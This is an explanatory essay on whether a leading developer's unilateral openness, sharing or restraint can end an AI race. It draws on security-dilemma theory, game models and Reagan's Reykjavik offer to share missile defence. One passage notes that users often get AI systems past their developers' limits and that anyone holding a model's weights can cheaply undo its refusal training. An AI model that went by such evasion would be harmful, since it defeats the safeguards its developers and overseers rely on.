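# Can a leading developer's unilateral openness, sharing or restraint end a dangerous technology race?

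## Competitive spirals and the case for moving first

In a technology race, rival developers, whether companies or states, hurry to build something before the others do. If the technology is dangerous, a developer that stops to test it and take precautions gives its rivals time to pull ahead, so all of them may skimp on safety even though all would prefer a slower and safer contest. In a competitive spiral, each rival speeds up or takes fewer precautions because it fears the others will, which confirms the others' fears. Scholars of international politics developed the idea to explain arms races. Many people now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), where companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another and the United States competes with China.

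One proposed way out is for the leader, the developer furthest ahead, to act before any rival has agreed to do the same. This unilateral move can be openness (letting others see its capabilities, plans, methods or conduct), sharing (giving a rival something it can use, such as technology or part of the proceeds) or restraint (not building, testing or deploying as fast as it could). The leader hopes that a laggard, a rival that is behind but could still catch up, will reciprocate, but the laggard may instead take what the leader offers and keep racing.

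### The security dilemma

John Herz named the underlying problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Where groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to worry that the others will attack or dominate it, so each acquires power. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Herz called this the "vicious circle of security and power accumulation", and it can begin even if no group wants conquest.

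*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines the dilemma as the problem that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Individuals can usually protect themselves without threatening their neighbors, for example by putting bars on their windows. But a navy large enough to protect Britain's shipping lanes could also raid any coast and seize any colony, whatever the British intended. British ministers saw that a superior German fleet would expose Britain to invasion, but they were slower to see that the Royal Navy already threatened German trade and colonies.

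Jervis also reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 that shows how such a race looks to one of the countries in it. The memorandum discusses whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, it would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted a good deal of money, but it would be no worse off. The memorandum therefore favoured building, but it left out the case in which neither side built.

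A spiral can occur without anyone making a mistake. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera distinguishes a kind that stems from the security dilemma itself, in which a state knows that its precautions threaten others and takes them anyway. To end such a race, the rivals need some reason to feel safe without the precautions, because clearing up misunderstandings will not be enough.

### When concessions calm and when they encourage

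Advising a leader would be easy if fear always drove rivals. Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* contrasts two accounts of conflict, and a handout for an MIT course on American foreign policy, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, compares them.

In the spiral model, one side applies pressure and expects compliance. The pressure frightens or angers the other side, which becomes more belligerent. The first side concludes that it was too mild and presses harder, until two states with minor differences are close to war. The remedy is conciliation. In the deterrence model, one side makes a concession and expects goodwill. The other side concludes that its threats worked and makes more of them. When the first side finally refuses to concede more, the other side does not believe it is serious. Conciliation therefore causes the war in this model,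 and the remedy is firmness.

The usual example of a spiral is the Anglo-German naval race before 1914, and the usual example of failed deterrence is Neville Chamberlain's concession of the Sudetenland to Hitler at Munich in 1938. Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024), an explainer from a political science site, sums up Jervis's answer to which model is right as "it depends": a rival content with the status quo will probably accept a compromise, but one that wants to overturn it will read the offer as weakness. Leaders can rarely be sure which kind of rival they have. Jervis thought that the lessons of one war helped to cause the next. The British were inclined to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of how they explained the First World War.

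The MIT handout offers four tests for choosing between the models: whether the other side is an aggressor and knows it, whether its claims are legitimate, how strong it is, and whether the concessions are cumulative, so that each makes the next easier to take. Conceding to a strong rival is riskier because it is more likely to think its threats forced the concession. The strength test favors concessions by the leader in a technology race, since its rival is by definition behind, but the last test weighs against them because technology is highly cumulative.

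### Two games and one table

Game theory can define the two kinds of rival precisely. A security-seeker prefers mutual restraint to racing while the other holds back, and an exploiter has the opposite preference. The table gives a developer's payoff for each combination of choices. The numbers are illustrative, and for now only their order matters.

| The developer's choice | Payoff if the other holds back | Payoff if the other races |
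|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 8 for a security-seeker, 12 for an exploiter | 4 |

Two security-seekers are in an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each leave to chase a rabbit. Each does best by matching the other: holding back yields 10 rather than 8 if the other holds back, and racing yields 4 rather than 0 if the other races. The game has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both players prefer restraint. Two exploiters are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does (12 rather than 10 if the other holds back, 4 rather than 0 if the other races), so in a single round both race and get 4 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 10 each.

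An assurance game can still lead to a race that neither side wants. Suppose two security-seekers must choose without seeing each other's choice, and each puts the chance that the other will hold back at *p*. Holding back has an expected value of 10*p*, and racing has an expected value of 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 4*p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is above two thirds, so two developers who each put the chance of the other's restraint at 60% will both race.

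Doubts of this kind compound. Suppose each developer sees a 30% chance that its rival is an exploiter, who will race regardless. If every security-seeker were certain to hold back, *p* would be 70%, just above the threshold for holding back. But if a developer thinks that one security-seeker in ten will race out of fear, *p* drops to 63%. The developer then races, and so does any rival that reasons the same way. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) formally distinguishes three sources of trouble: uncertainty about the adversary's preferences or capabilities, imperfect observation of its actions, and uncertainty about its beliefs. In the paper's model of a repeated security dilemma, where each side learns gradually about the other, conflict can spiral, get stuck or come and go in cycles.

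### Changing beliefs and changing payoffs

A leader's first move can work in two ways, and the table shows why it matters which one a given rival requires.

Openness and restraint change what the laggard believes. If the leader visibly holds back, and the laggard trusts that it will go on doing so, the laggard no longer has to guess at *p*. A security-seeker gets 10 from holding back and 8 from racing, so it holds back too. An exploiter gets 12 from racing, so it races, and the leader's payoff drops from 4 to 0. Changing the laggard's beliefs is therefore enough to end the race only in the assurance game.

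Sharing changes what the rival gains. Jervis noted that a state can benefit when the rewards of cooperation rise, even if the whole increase goes to the other side, because the other side becomes more likely to cooperate. Suppose the leader promises an exploiter 3 of its own 10 in return for restraint. The exploiter now gets 13 for holding back and 12 for racing, so its best reply to the leader's restraint is to hold back too. The leader keeps 7, which is less than 10 but more than the 4 it gets from a mutual race.

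The bargain works only if the leader gives the 3 on condition that the exploiter holds back. If the leader hands it over in advance and for good, the exploiter gets 13 for holding back and 15 for racing, so it still does better by racing. Even a conditional transfer requires trust, because it gives the exploiter the preferences of a security-seeker, which would still race if it expected the leader to race. The exploiter has some reason to expect this, since a security-seeking leader that gets 7 under the bargain could get 8 by breaking it and racing alone. The leader therefore has to make its own promise hard to break, or at least back it with a costly signal, an act by which an actor with worse intentions would lose too much. Jervis added in a footnote that the benefits must not leave the other side better able to threaten the state later, a condition that is hard to meet with technology.

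Repeated play can also hold an exploiter to restraint. Suppose the two sides meet repeatedly, and each will respond to a single betrayal by racing from then on. An exploiter that races against a restrained leader gains 2 now (12 instead of 10) but loses 6 in every later round (4 instead of 10). If the chance of another round is always at least one in four, the expected losses match or outweigh the gain. The two sides must not know in advance which round is the last, because an exploiter would have nothing to lose by racing in it. They must also be able to detect a betrayal, so Jervis recommended inspection. He also recommended breaking one large transaction into many small ones, so that no single betrayal gains much.

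Repetition alone does not start cooperation. Two rivals that are already racing can go on racing forever, each correctly expecting the other to continue, unless someone breaks the pattern. Repetition also does not help if one round can settle the contest, because a developer that believes the next system will give it a permanent lead will not be deterred by a threat to race later.

### The argument in five premises

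Put together, the case for a unilateral move by the leader runs as follows.

1. Fear drives the race, at least in part.
2. The leader can afford to move.
3. The rival will believe the move.
4. The rival gains more by answering than by exploiting.
5. The leader can recover if it is wrong.

If all five premises hold, the leader should move without waiting for a treaty. Each premise can fail separately, and people who reject the conclusion often dispute different ones.

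The first premise includes the words "in part" because developers have mixed motives. Reassurance can remove the part of the race that fear explains, but if ambition explains all of it, only a change in payoffs will help.

The strategy of moving first rests on Jervis's observation that a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does, so the two need not choose simultaneously. His example is the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the US margin of safety was wide enough that the country would be in no danger even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead made catastrophe all but certain. They disagreed about the margin, and one could take either side without settling what Moscow wanted. But a state that is safe because it is more powerful than almost everyone else is also in a position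 to exploit them, which makes them apprehensive, so the lead that makes a first move safe is part of what the laggard fears.

The third premise fails more easily than leaders expect, because people who know their own intentions are peaceful tend to assume that everyone else knows it too. In the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation which claimed the treaty was directed against it should remember the proverb about the guilty who flee when no man pursues. An official who reasons like this takes a rival's alarm as proof of guilt and sees no point in reassuring it. In *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations*, Freeman (2025) wants Washington and Beijing to begin with unilateral steps and notes that the stronger party typically goes first. The obstacles she lists are President Trump's record of abrupt changes of course and the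 Chinese state's preference for secrecy. Most of the easier steps she proposes require little more than statements by leaders, which are easy to disbelieve because they take so little to make.

The fourth premise separates the two games. It already holds for a security-seeker, but for an exploiter the leader has to make it true, through sharing or the prospect of future rounds. The fifth premise determines how good the odds must be before moving first is worth the risk, because a leader that can detect defection and resume racing risks much less than the fall from 4 to 0.

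### Which game are AI developers playing?

According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the prevailing view is that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is in each state's own interest whatever its rival does. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong post, rejects the popular version of this argument, which is that if we don't build the AI, another company or China will, and that would be worse.

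In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) make the most careful case for this reading. They study artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In their basic model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less weight to risk. Exactly one country gets AGI and receives a first-mover payoff, while the other gets what it can from adopting the technology later. When the first-mover advantage exceeds the perceived risks of acceleration, both countries have an incentive to accelerate. They can end up in a position where neither can slow down alone without losing out, though both would gain by slowing down together. In *Who will save the world from a US-China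 AI arms race?*, Capri (2026) describes the same problem in military AI, where each side accelerates to avoid falling victim to the other.

AI companies' own employees seem to agree. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 of them signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged Washington to back an international framework able to slow development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that competitive pressure prevents any one lab from slowing alone. The signatories prefer slowing together to racing together and fear slowing alone, which fits an assurance game as well as it fits the classic prisoner's dilemma Axios describes. The two games differ in whether a lab would still race once it was sure that its rivals had stopped, and the petition, as Axios reports it, doesn't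 show which is the case.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman make the best case for the assurance reading. They write about artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, and describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to cooperate but is better off defecting if the other defects. In their example, the United States is on the brink of superintelligence and believes that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead. It expects this to lead to either a loss of control or Chinese military dominance, which it considers equally bad. Leaving aside the value of a safe success, the United States should then stop if it thinks its own chance of losing control is above 20%. The argument depends on decision-makers holding beliefs like these. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that any realistic commitment between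 states could change the relative payoffs when survival is at stake. If they are right, this limits what sharing can do in the most dangerous races.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, reach the stag hunt by a different argument. They argue that one country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it, so there is no single prize to fight over, and both sides gain from trade and from preventing dangerous mistakes. This is persuasive about commerce but much less so about military power, which is what the pessimists have in mind and where one side's advantage is almost by definition the other's disadvantage.

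The two camps disagree more about the inputs to the game theory than about the theory itself. Abraham and colleagues, despite their title, also find that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived costs of AGI exceed the first-mover advantage. The table can illustrate this if the exploiter's 12 is the value of winning alone without an accident and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, as Roussel and colleagues assume. If the developer scores a catastrophe at 0, no worse than being left behind, racing is worth 0.85 × 12, or 10.2, which is still more than 10. If it scores a catastrophe at −5, racing is worth only 9.45. The exploiter then becomes a security-seeker because it considers a catastrophe worse than it did before, even if it cares no more about others.

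Roussel and colleagues build on this idea with a model of two states, each of which races or pauses. The outcome depends on four variables: the gap between frontrunner and laggard, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build one. The model has four possible scenarios. In "safe harmony", both states pause. In "preemption", which dominates when the rivals are nearly level, both race even if they expect ruin. "Trust" is the assurance game. In "subversion", the frontrunner fears catastrophe enough to pause, and the laggard takes the opportunity to race.

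Subversion ought to worry anyone who favours a first move, because the leader's restraint is sincere and even rational, yet the race continues without the leader. It also shows that a leader and a laggard can be playing different games. The paper is a preprint, and its 15% figure comes from surveys of expert opinion, so the map is better evidence of what matters than of where the world now stands. The paper concedes that the room for a moratorium looks limited today, but argues that it is growing because people increasingly see the risk as grave. Much of the evidence for this is open letters and opinion polls, whose signatories and respondents are mostly not the people who would order a pause.

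Some scholars question the standard games themselves. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a political science article from 1983, contends that the conflicts scholars explain with a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma seldom fit either game well. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage, which a table limited to racing and holding back leaves out.

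The remaining factual question is what China, usually cast as the laggard in these arguments, wants. Three papers lean towards the spiral model. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin thinks the belief behind Washington's strategy needs a closer look in key parts. That belief is that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent advantage, so maximum acceleration is the only rational course. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) goes further, arguing that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the story of a race to superintelligence, and that this story could provoke Beijing into one. Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, likewise warns in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race encourages policymakers to read even precautions as offensive moves.

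The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues that a unilateral moratorium would hand China an enormous advantage, Roussel and colleagues report. Its evidence is that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, had announced a roadmap towards artificial superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, before prominent researchers called in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence until it could be built safely. The institute may be right about the advantage, but a laggard would announce such a plan whether it hoped to overtake a cautious leader or had heard American officials declare a race and was afraid of losing it.

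## How a leader can make its intentions believable

A laggard's published roadmap may not reveal whether it is frightened or ambitious, and a leader's promises are just as ambiguous. A leader that means to hold back will say so, but so will a leader that wants its rival to relax while it races. Game theorists call such statements "cheap talk" because they require no sacrifice from the speaker.

The payoff table in the previous section shows why an exploiter would readily promise restraint: it gains more from being believed than a security-seeker does. Suppose a rival will hold back if it believes a developer's promise and race if it doesn't. If the rival doesn't believe the promise, both sides race and the developer gets 4, whichever type it is. A security-seeker that is believed gets 10, a gain of 6. An exploiter that is believed gets 12, a gain of 8, because it races while the rival holds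 back.

Making the promise expensive doesn't help if the expense is the same for everyone. Suppose a developer has to burn some of its own money to be believed. There is no amount that only the security-seeker would pay. If the amount is 5, both the security-seeker and the exploiter will pay it. At 7, only the exploiter will pay, so paying becomes evidence of bad intentions. At 9, neither will pay.

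A rival can use a gesture to distinguish a security-seeker from an exploiter if the exploiter would lose more by making it. Suppose a security-seeker would otherwise gain 6 and an exploiter 8, but making the gesture would lose them 3 and 9 respectively. The security-seeker would still come out ahead by 3, while the exploiter would end up losing 1, so only the security-seeker makes the gesture. A leader might create this difference by letting foreign inspectors into its laboratories. Any leader would lose something, say 3, in leaked secrets and lost time. An exploiter would lose another 6, because the inspectors would find its hidden project and the rival would start to race. A believable gesture therefore has to damage plans that only an untrustworthy leader would have, not just hurt whoever makes it.

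A leader can sometimes make its intentions believable just by announcing them, if other people act on the announcement. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* models leaders whose announcements lead firms to make expensive adjustments because they expect cooperation. In the model, the costs of those adjustments allow a well-meaning leader to reveal its intentions just by announcing that it will cooperate. A promise that doesn't lead any firm to reorganise its business is still cheap talk.

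### Kydd's reassurance game

Kydd (2000) worked out in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* when costly signals can build trust between rivals. His central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe his game in detail and test it in a laboratory.

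The game has two players, and each is either a security-seeker or an exploiter. Each player knows its own type but not the other's. A player's trust is the probability it assigns to the other being a security-seeker. They play two rounds, and the stakes can differ between rounds. In the first round, both choose at the same time whether to hold back or race. A player that holds back gets the worst payoff if the other races. Each then sees what the other did, revises its trust and chooses again in the second round.

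How much a gesture should raise a laggard's trust depends on how likely security-seekers and exploiters each are to make it. Suppose the laggard starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the leader is a security-seeker, and needs that chance to be two thirds before it will hold back. It thinks 90% of security-seekers and 30% of exploiters would make the gesture. Out of 100 possible leaders, 45 security-seekers and 15 exploiters would then make it, so a laggard that sees the gesture should raise its trust to 45 out of 60, or 75%, which is enough for it to hold back. But if 60% of exploiters would make the gesture, trust rises to only 60% and the laggard still races.

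The number of exploiters who imitate security-seekers depends on the first-round stakes. The table below shows each type's expected total over both rounds, using the payoffs from the previous section and starting each player with 30% trust. It assumes that players treat anyone who held back in the first round as a security-seeker and anyone who raced as an exploiter.

| First-round stakes, compared with the second round | Security-seeker holds back | Security-seeker races | Exploiter holds back | Exploiter races |
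|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 7.30 | 6.60 | 7.90 | 7.20 |
| Three quarters | 8.05 | 7.90 | 8.65 | 8.80 |
| Equal | 8.80 | 9.20 | 9.40 | 10.40 |

A security-seeker that holds back at three-quarter stakes has a 30% chance of facing another security-seeker, in which case it gets 7.5 now and 10 later. It has a 70% chance of facing an exploiter, in which case it gets nothing now and 4 later. Its expected total is 8.05, slightly more than the 7.90 it could expect from racing.

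Holding back in the first round distinguishes security-seekers from exploiters only when the first-round stakes are about 71% to 82% of the second-round stakes. In that range, security-seekers hold back and exploiters race. If the first-round stakes are half the second-round stakes, exploiters also hold back, because they are waiting for the bigger prize in the second round. If the stakes are equal, even security-seekers find holding back too risky.

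Kydd later claimed that however little security-seekers trust each other at first, they can always find a suitable signal by starting with small enough stakes. This is true for the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes used, in which being believed is worth the same to both types. But with the payoffs in the table above, being believed is worth more to an exploiter, and no first-round stakes will separate the types once trust falls below about 22%. Reassurance is therefore harder when winning alone is very valuable, as many people expect it to be in AI.

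A leader that moves alone is in a slightly different position from Kydd's players, because it gives the laggard evidence about itself but learns nothing about the laggard until the laggard responds.

To test whether people behave as Kydd's theory predicts, Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play the game for money at Purdue University. They played in random pairs. Each player knew their own type and the chance of facing a security-seeker, which was a third, a half or two thirds. The first-round stakes ranged from a fifth of the second-round stakes to double them. Between rounds, players guessed each other's type and earned 50 cents for a correct guess.

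As Kydd predicted, holding back was a stronger signal when the stakes were higher. Security-seekers made up less than 60% of the players who held back at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest, and other players trusted restraint more as the stakes rose. Pairs of security-seekers were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

But they cooperated much less than the theory predicts. Across all levels of trust, the share of security-seeking pairs that cooperated in the second round peaked at just over 40%, and even with high initial trust it peaked at 54%. With low initial trust, 60% to 80% of these pairs ended in conflict even at intermediate stakes. Pessimism explains some of this. In conditions where a security-seeker would have earned more by holding back in the first round, players raced 43.4% of the time. The players who raced guessed correctly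 about their partners 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who held back.

Students playing a stranger for a dollar are in a very different position from a government or an AI company. Unlike these players, real leaders can talk to each other and study each other's records, but they also have much more to lose if they are fooled. Yoder and Haynes chose conditions that favoured cooperation, so the low rates are a reason for caution. A leader can expect a well-chosen signal to improve its odds, but it should plan for the possibility that even a security-seeking rival won't believe it.

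### Gestures that expose the sender

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, raises the more basic objection that a state often has to make itself more vulnerable to attack to show that its motives are peaceful. In the signalling example, the security-seeker gave up only 3. If the only convincing gesture is to scrap half its weapons, and it loses 7 in security by doing so, it will refuse, because being believed is worth only 6. Smaller gestures may be safe, but then an exploiter can also make them without losing too much. Yoder and Haynes call this the "Goldilocks problem". Rosato, in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, is more pessimistic still, arguing that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete.

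One reply is that the danger depends on whether countries can tell defensive means from offensive ones. A country that wants only to protect itself can scrap its landing craft and keep its coastal guns. This barely weakens its defences, but it would ruin the plans of a country that intended to invade. In one of Freeman's proposals for Washington and Beijing, the United States could make a similar gesture by refraining from expanding missile defence in the Indo-Pacific, in a way that China could verify, and making clear that it meant the step as reassurance.

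Montgomery accepts that the distinction between offence and defence matters but thinks it is not enough. If defence is much easier than attack, every state will build defences, including those that hope to attack later, so building them reveals little. A state would have to give up a great deal to show that it had no such hopes. He concludes that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offence and defence can be told apart and neither has the advantage.

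These conditions are narrow, and AI does not obviously meet them. A system that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break in through them. A leader that is far ahead can accept some extra danger, so Montgomery's objection is weaker against it than against a state whose rivals are level with it. But a leader that is far ahead can also make the gesture while only pretending to have good intentions. A leader can get around this by giving up something that matters to a plan of domination and has little other use, but such things are hard to find in a technology as general as AI.

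### Promises about a future advantage

Kydd's players reassure each other about what they will do in the next round of a fairly stable relationship, but a technology leader may have to reassure its rivals about what it will do once it is far stronger than they are. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could do this. They are worried about AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks, which some writers think would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way on everything indefinitely. Patell and Guest use the term "trampling" for using this advantage to threaten other states' survival. Governments that expected the United States to trample them might go to war to prevent it.

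Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean a commitment by the United States not to trample anyone, which it could make while still building AI at full speed. They sort the costs that could make such a commitment credible into four kinds.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that voters or allies would punish it for breaking |
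| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible | At once, but it gets the cost back if it keeps its promise | Assets that a third party holds |

Their model shows why sunk and installment costs fail. Suppose a preventive war would cost each side 20, and an aggressive leader would gain 50 by trampling its rival. A restrained leader would accept a cost of up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would accept up to 70, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to trample. Any cost too high for the aggressive leader would therefore be far too high for the restrained one. This is a more severe form of the problem with equal costs.

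The other two kinds work by penalizing a leader that breaks its promise. If the penalty is at least 50, even an aggressive leader does better by keeping the promise. In most versions of the model, both kinds of leader then make the promise and keep it, so the rival never learns which kind it faces. The rival doesn't need to know, because the penalty has removed the leader's incentive to trample. Paying an exploiter to hold back works in the same way, by changing what it wants to do without changing its character.

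Patell and Guest identify two problems that make such promises hard to believe. The first, the power shift problem, is that the commitment has to bind the leader after its power has grown. A penalty of 50 is enough if trampling others is worth 50, but not if AI makes it worth 500. Losing a sum that looks like a fortune today might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. Reputation may also matter less. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments can punish a country only if it still needs something from them. Patell and Guest think the leader would still have some reason to keep its promise, since ruling as a tyrant might be less attractive than growing richer than everyone else, but probably not enough to make a pledge credible on its own.

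The type shift problem is that the leader's intentions may change. A new government may take over, or the same officials may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach. In the model, suppose the rival would lose 100 if it were trampled and 20 if it fought a preventive war. Even if the rival is certain that the leader is restrained today, it will refrain from war only if it thinks the chance of a change for the worse is 20% or less. Neither a good record nor a sincere president can fully remove this doubt, because no president has had such power before.

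Both problems get worse as the lead grows, since the leader has more to gain by breaking its word and its rivals have less power to punish it. This complicates the case for moving first, because concessions are least risky for a leader when it is far ahead, which is also when its promises about the future are hardest to believe.

Patell and Guest are nevertheless fairly hopeful, because rivals are unlikely to be certain about any of this. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if it is, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it to trample others. The combined risk is 10%, below the 20% at which the rival would go to war. If the rival became certain of the first two points, the risk would rise to 40%, and the United States would have to halve the rival's suspicion to prevent war. Uncertainty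 about the lead therefore reduces how much reassurance the rival needs. Rivals may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the commitment only has to last until they do.

This is a good argument about war but a weaker one about racing. A government has to be much more frightened to start a preventive war with a nuclear power than to speed up its own AI programme. If racing would protect the rival as well as war would, and the rival would lose only 5 by racing, it would race if it put the risk above 5%. A 10% risk would then keep it racing without leading it to start a war. Patell and Guest mention in a footnote that fear of American AI could make other governments more reckless in developing their own, but reducing that danger is not their main aim.

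### Making betrayal impossible

The strongest commitment would leave the leader unable to break its word. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. For example, the United States might build AI systems that lack the capabilities needed to trample others, or that refuse to help do so even when their operators ask. A rival that was sure of the guarantee would have no reason to fear the leader's future ambitions.

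Developers do not yet know how to make such guarantees. Users can often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can also cheaply undo much of its training to refuse harmful requests. Rivals would also have to check that the United States had no secret systems, perhaps by tracking large numbers of chips across the country. A harmless system might still help invent a weapon or build a more dangerous successor. Guaranteeing the behaviour of every later system would be harder still and require developers to give up some of their ability to correct mistakes.

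Patell and Guest therefore start with more modest measures. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their AI systems to behave. Congress could demand more say before the United States strikes first. The wording of such a law would matter. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, but an attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no people and be over in an hour. Some measures could also backfire. New rules for AI-derived weapons might reassure a rival about how the United States would use them, or convince it that such weapons were on the way.

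The most interesting of the more speculative ideas is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the United States keeps its promise. Money would work badly, because the United States could wait until it got the money back and then attack. AI chips might work better. The United States could put a large share of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely for as long as it likes. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. But the United States might take the chips back by force. Nobody knows how many chips would be enough to deter an aggressive president, and Congress would never agree to put too many of them abroad.

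They also consider "active shields", weapons that work only in defence. A weapon that could fire only after an enemy attack would have to detect the attack, and both sides would have reasons to fool it. A missile that switched itself off over a rival's territory would be simpler, because it would only have to track its location. But the rival would still need to check that nobody had removed the limit and that the United States had no unrestricted missiles elsewhere.

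Patell and Guest admit that these measures lie far outside current policy, and the model behind them is a set of simple games, not evidence about how governments behave. But the games give a useful test for any promise a leader makes. Rivals need to ask what the leader would lose by breaking the promise when it most wants to.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

President Ronald Reagan made a promise of this kind when he offered to share the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against ballistic missiles, with the Soviet Union. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, suspected that an effective shield would let the United States strike first. Even a shield that could not stop a full Soviet attack might stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. Gorbachev did not find Reagan's offer credible.

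Reagan and Gorbachev met again in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev proposed that both sides limit testing of any space-based parts of a missile defence to laboratories for ten years. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the first session, Reagan called the Soviet proposals "very encouraging" but noted differences, above all over this restriction.

Reagan gave a fuller answer that afternoon, which an American notetaker summarised in a *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). He said that the United States had neither the capability nor the intention to launch the first strike that the Soviets feared. He then proposed a treaty to eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles, so that neither side could combine missiles with a shield to gain an advantage. The United States would also commit itself by treaty to "share the benefits of strategic defense". When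 Reagan asked whether the negotiations that Gorbachev wanted would cover these ideas, Gorbachev said he would answer later. Reagan also appealed to his country's record. He said that after the Second World War, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it could have dictated to the whole world but had offered to put the weapons under international control.

According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Gorbachev argued the next morning that if the two countries were going to cut their nuclear arsenals, each had to be certain that the other could not act behind its back. He wanted both to promise that for ten years they would not withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, and would keep research on the Strategic Defense Initiative in the laboratory. Reagan repeated his offer to share the results of American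 research. He said the United States would do so out of self-interest, because a technology that everyone had would threaten no one. Gorbachev did not take up the offer, saying that he wanted to strengthen the ABM Treaty, not to revise it as the United States had proposed. When Secretary of State George Shultz later mentioned a cooperative move towards strategic defences, Gorbachev said that the Soviets did not recognise the concept.

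At Reykjavik, Gorbachev also said that he did not expect the Americans to share SDI when they would not even share oil-drilling technology.

His scepticism makes sense given the power shift problem. Reagan was offering to share a shield that did not yet exist, so the United States would have to keep the promise only once it had the shield and the Soviet Union did not. It would then have the most to gain from keeping the technology to itself, and the Soviet Union would be in a poor position to object. Reagan was right that a shared shield would threaten nobody, but his appeal to self-interest did not solve this problem, because a country with the only shield would not need to worry about being threatened.

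The type shift problem applied as well. When Gorbachev said that he might not be able to make the same proposals in a year or so, Reagan replied that he was in the same situation. Reagan meant this as a reason to reach a deal quickly, but it was also a reason to doubt that his successors would hand over the technology. A treaty would have bound them to some extent, but each side already suspected the other of bending agreements, and Reagan told Gorbachev that the Soviet Union was violating the ABM Treaty. He also conceded that there was little point in denying that the United States was hostile, since Gorbachev would have only his word for it.

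Gorbachev's demand for laboratory limits comes closer to the costly signal in the earlier example. Ten years without testing in space would have badly delayed a leader that planned to strike first from behind a shield, but would have mattered less to one that only wanted both sides to be safe in the end. Reagan refused. In the final session he offered to observe the ABM Treaty for ten years while continuing the "research, development, and testing" that it permitted, according to the *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986). The summit broke down over the laboratory limits, as The Nation's *October 11, 1986* recounts.

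The refusal does not prove that Reagan was an exploiter. He told Gorbachev that countries had kept their gas masks even after outlawing poison gas, and that a shield would protect everyone if somebody brought nuclear weapons back. A leader who believed this would see the laboratory limits as a serious loss of security, which is Montgomery's objection in practice. Reagan had also tied his hands by committing publicly to the programme that frightened the Soviet Union. He had promised the American people that SDI would contribute to peace and disarmament, and he said repeatedly that he could not retreat from that pledge.

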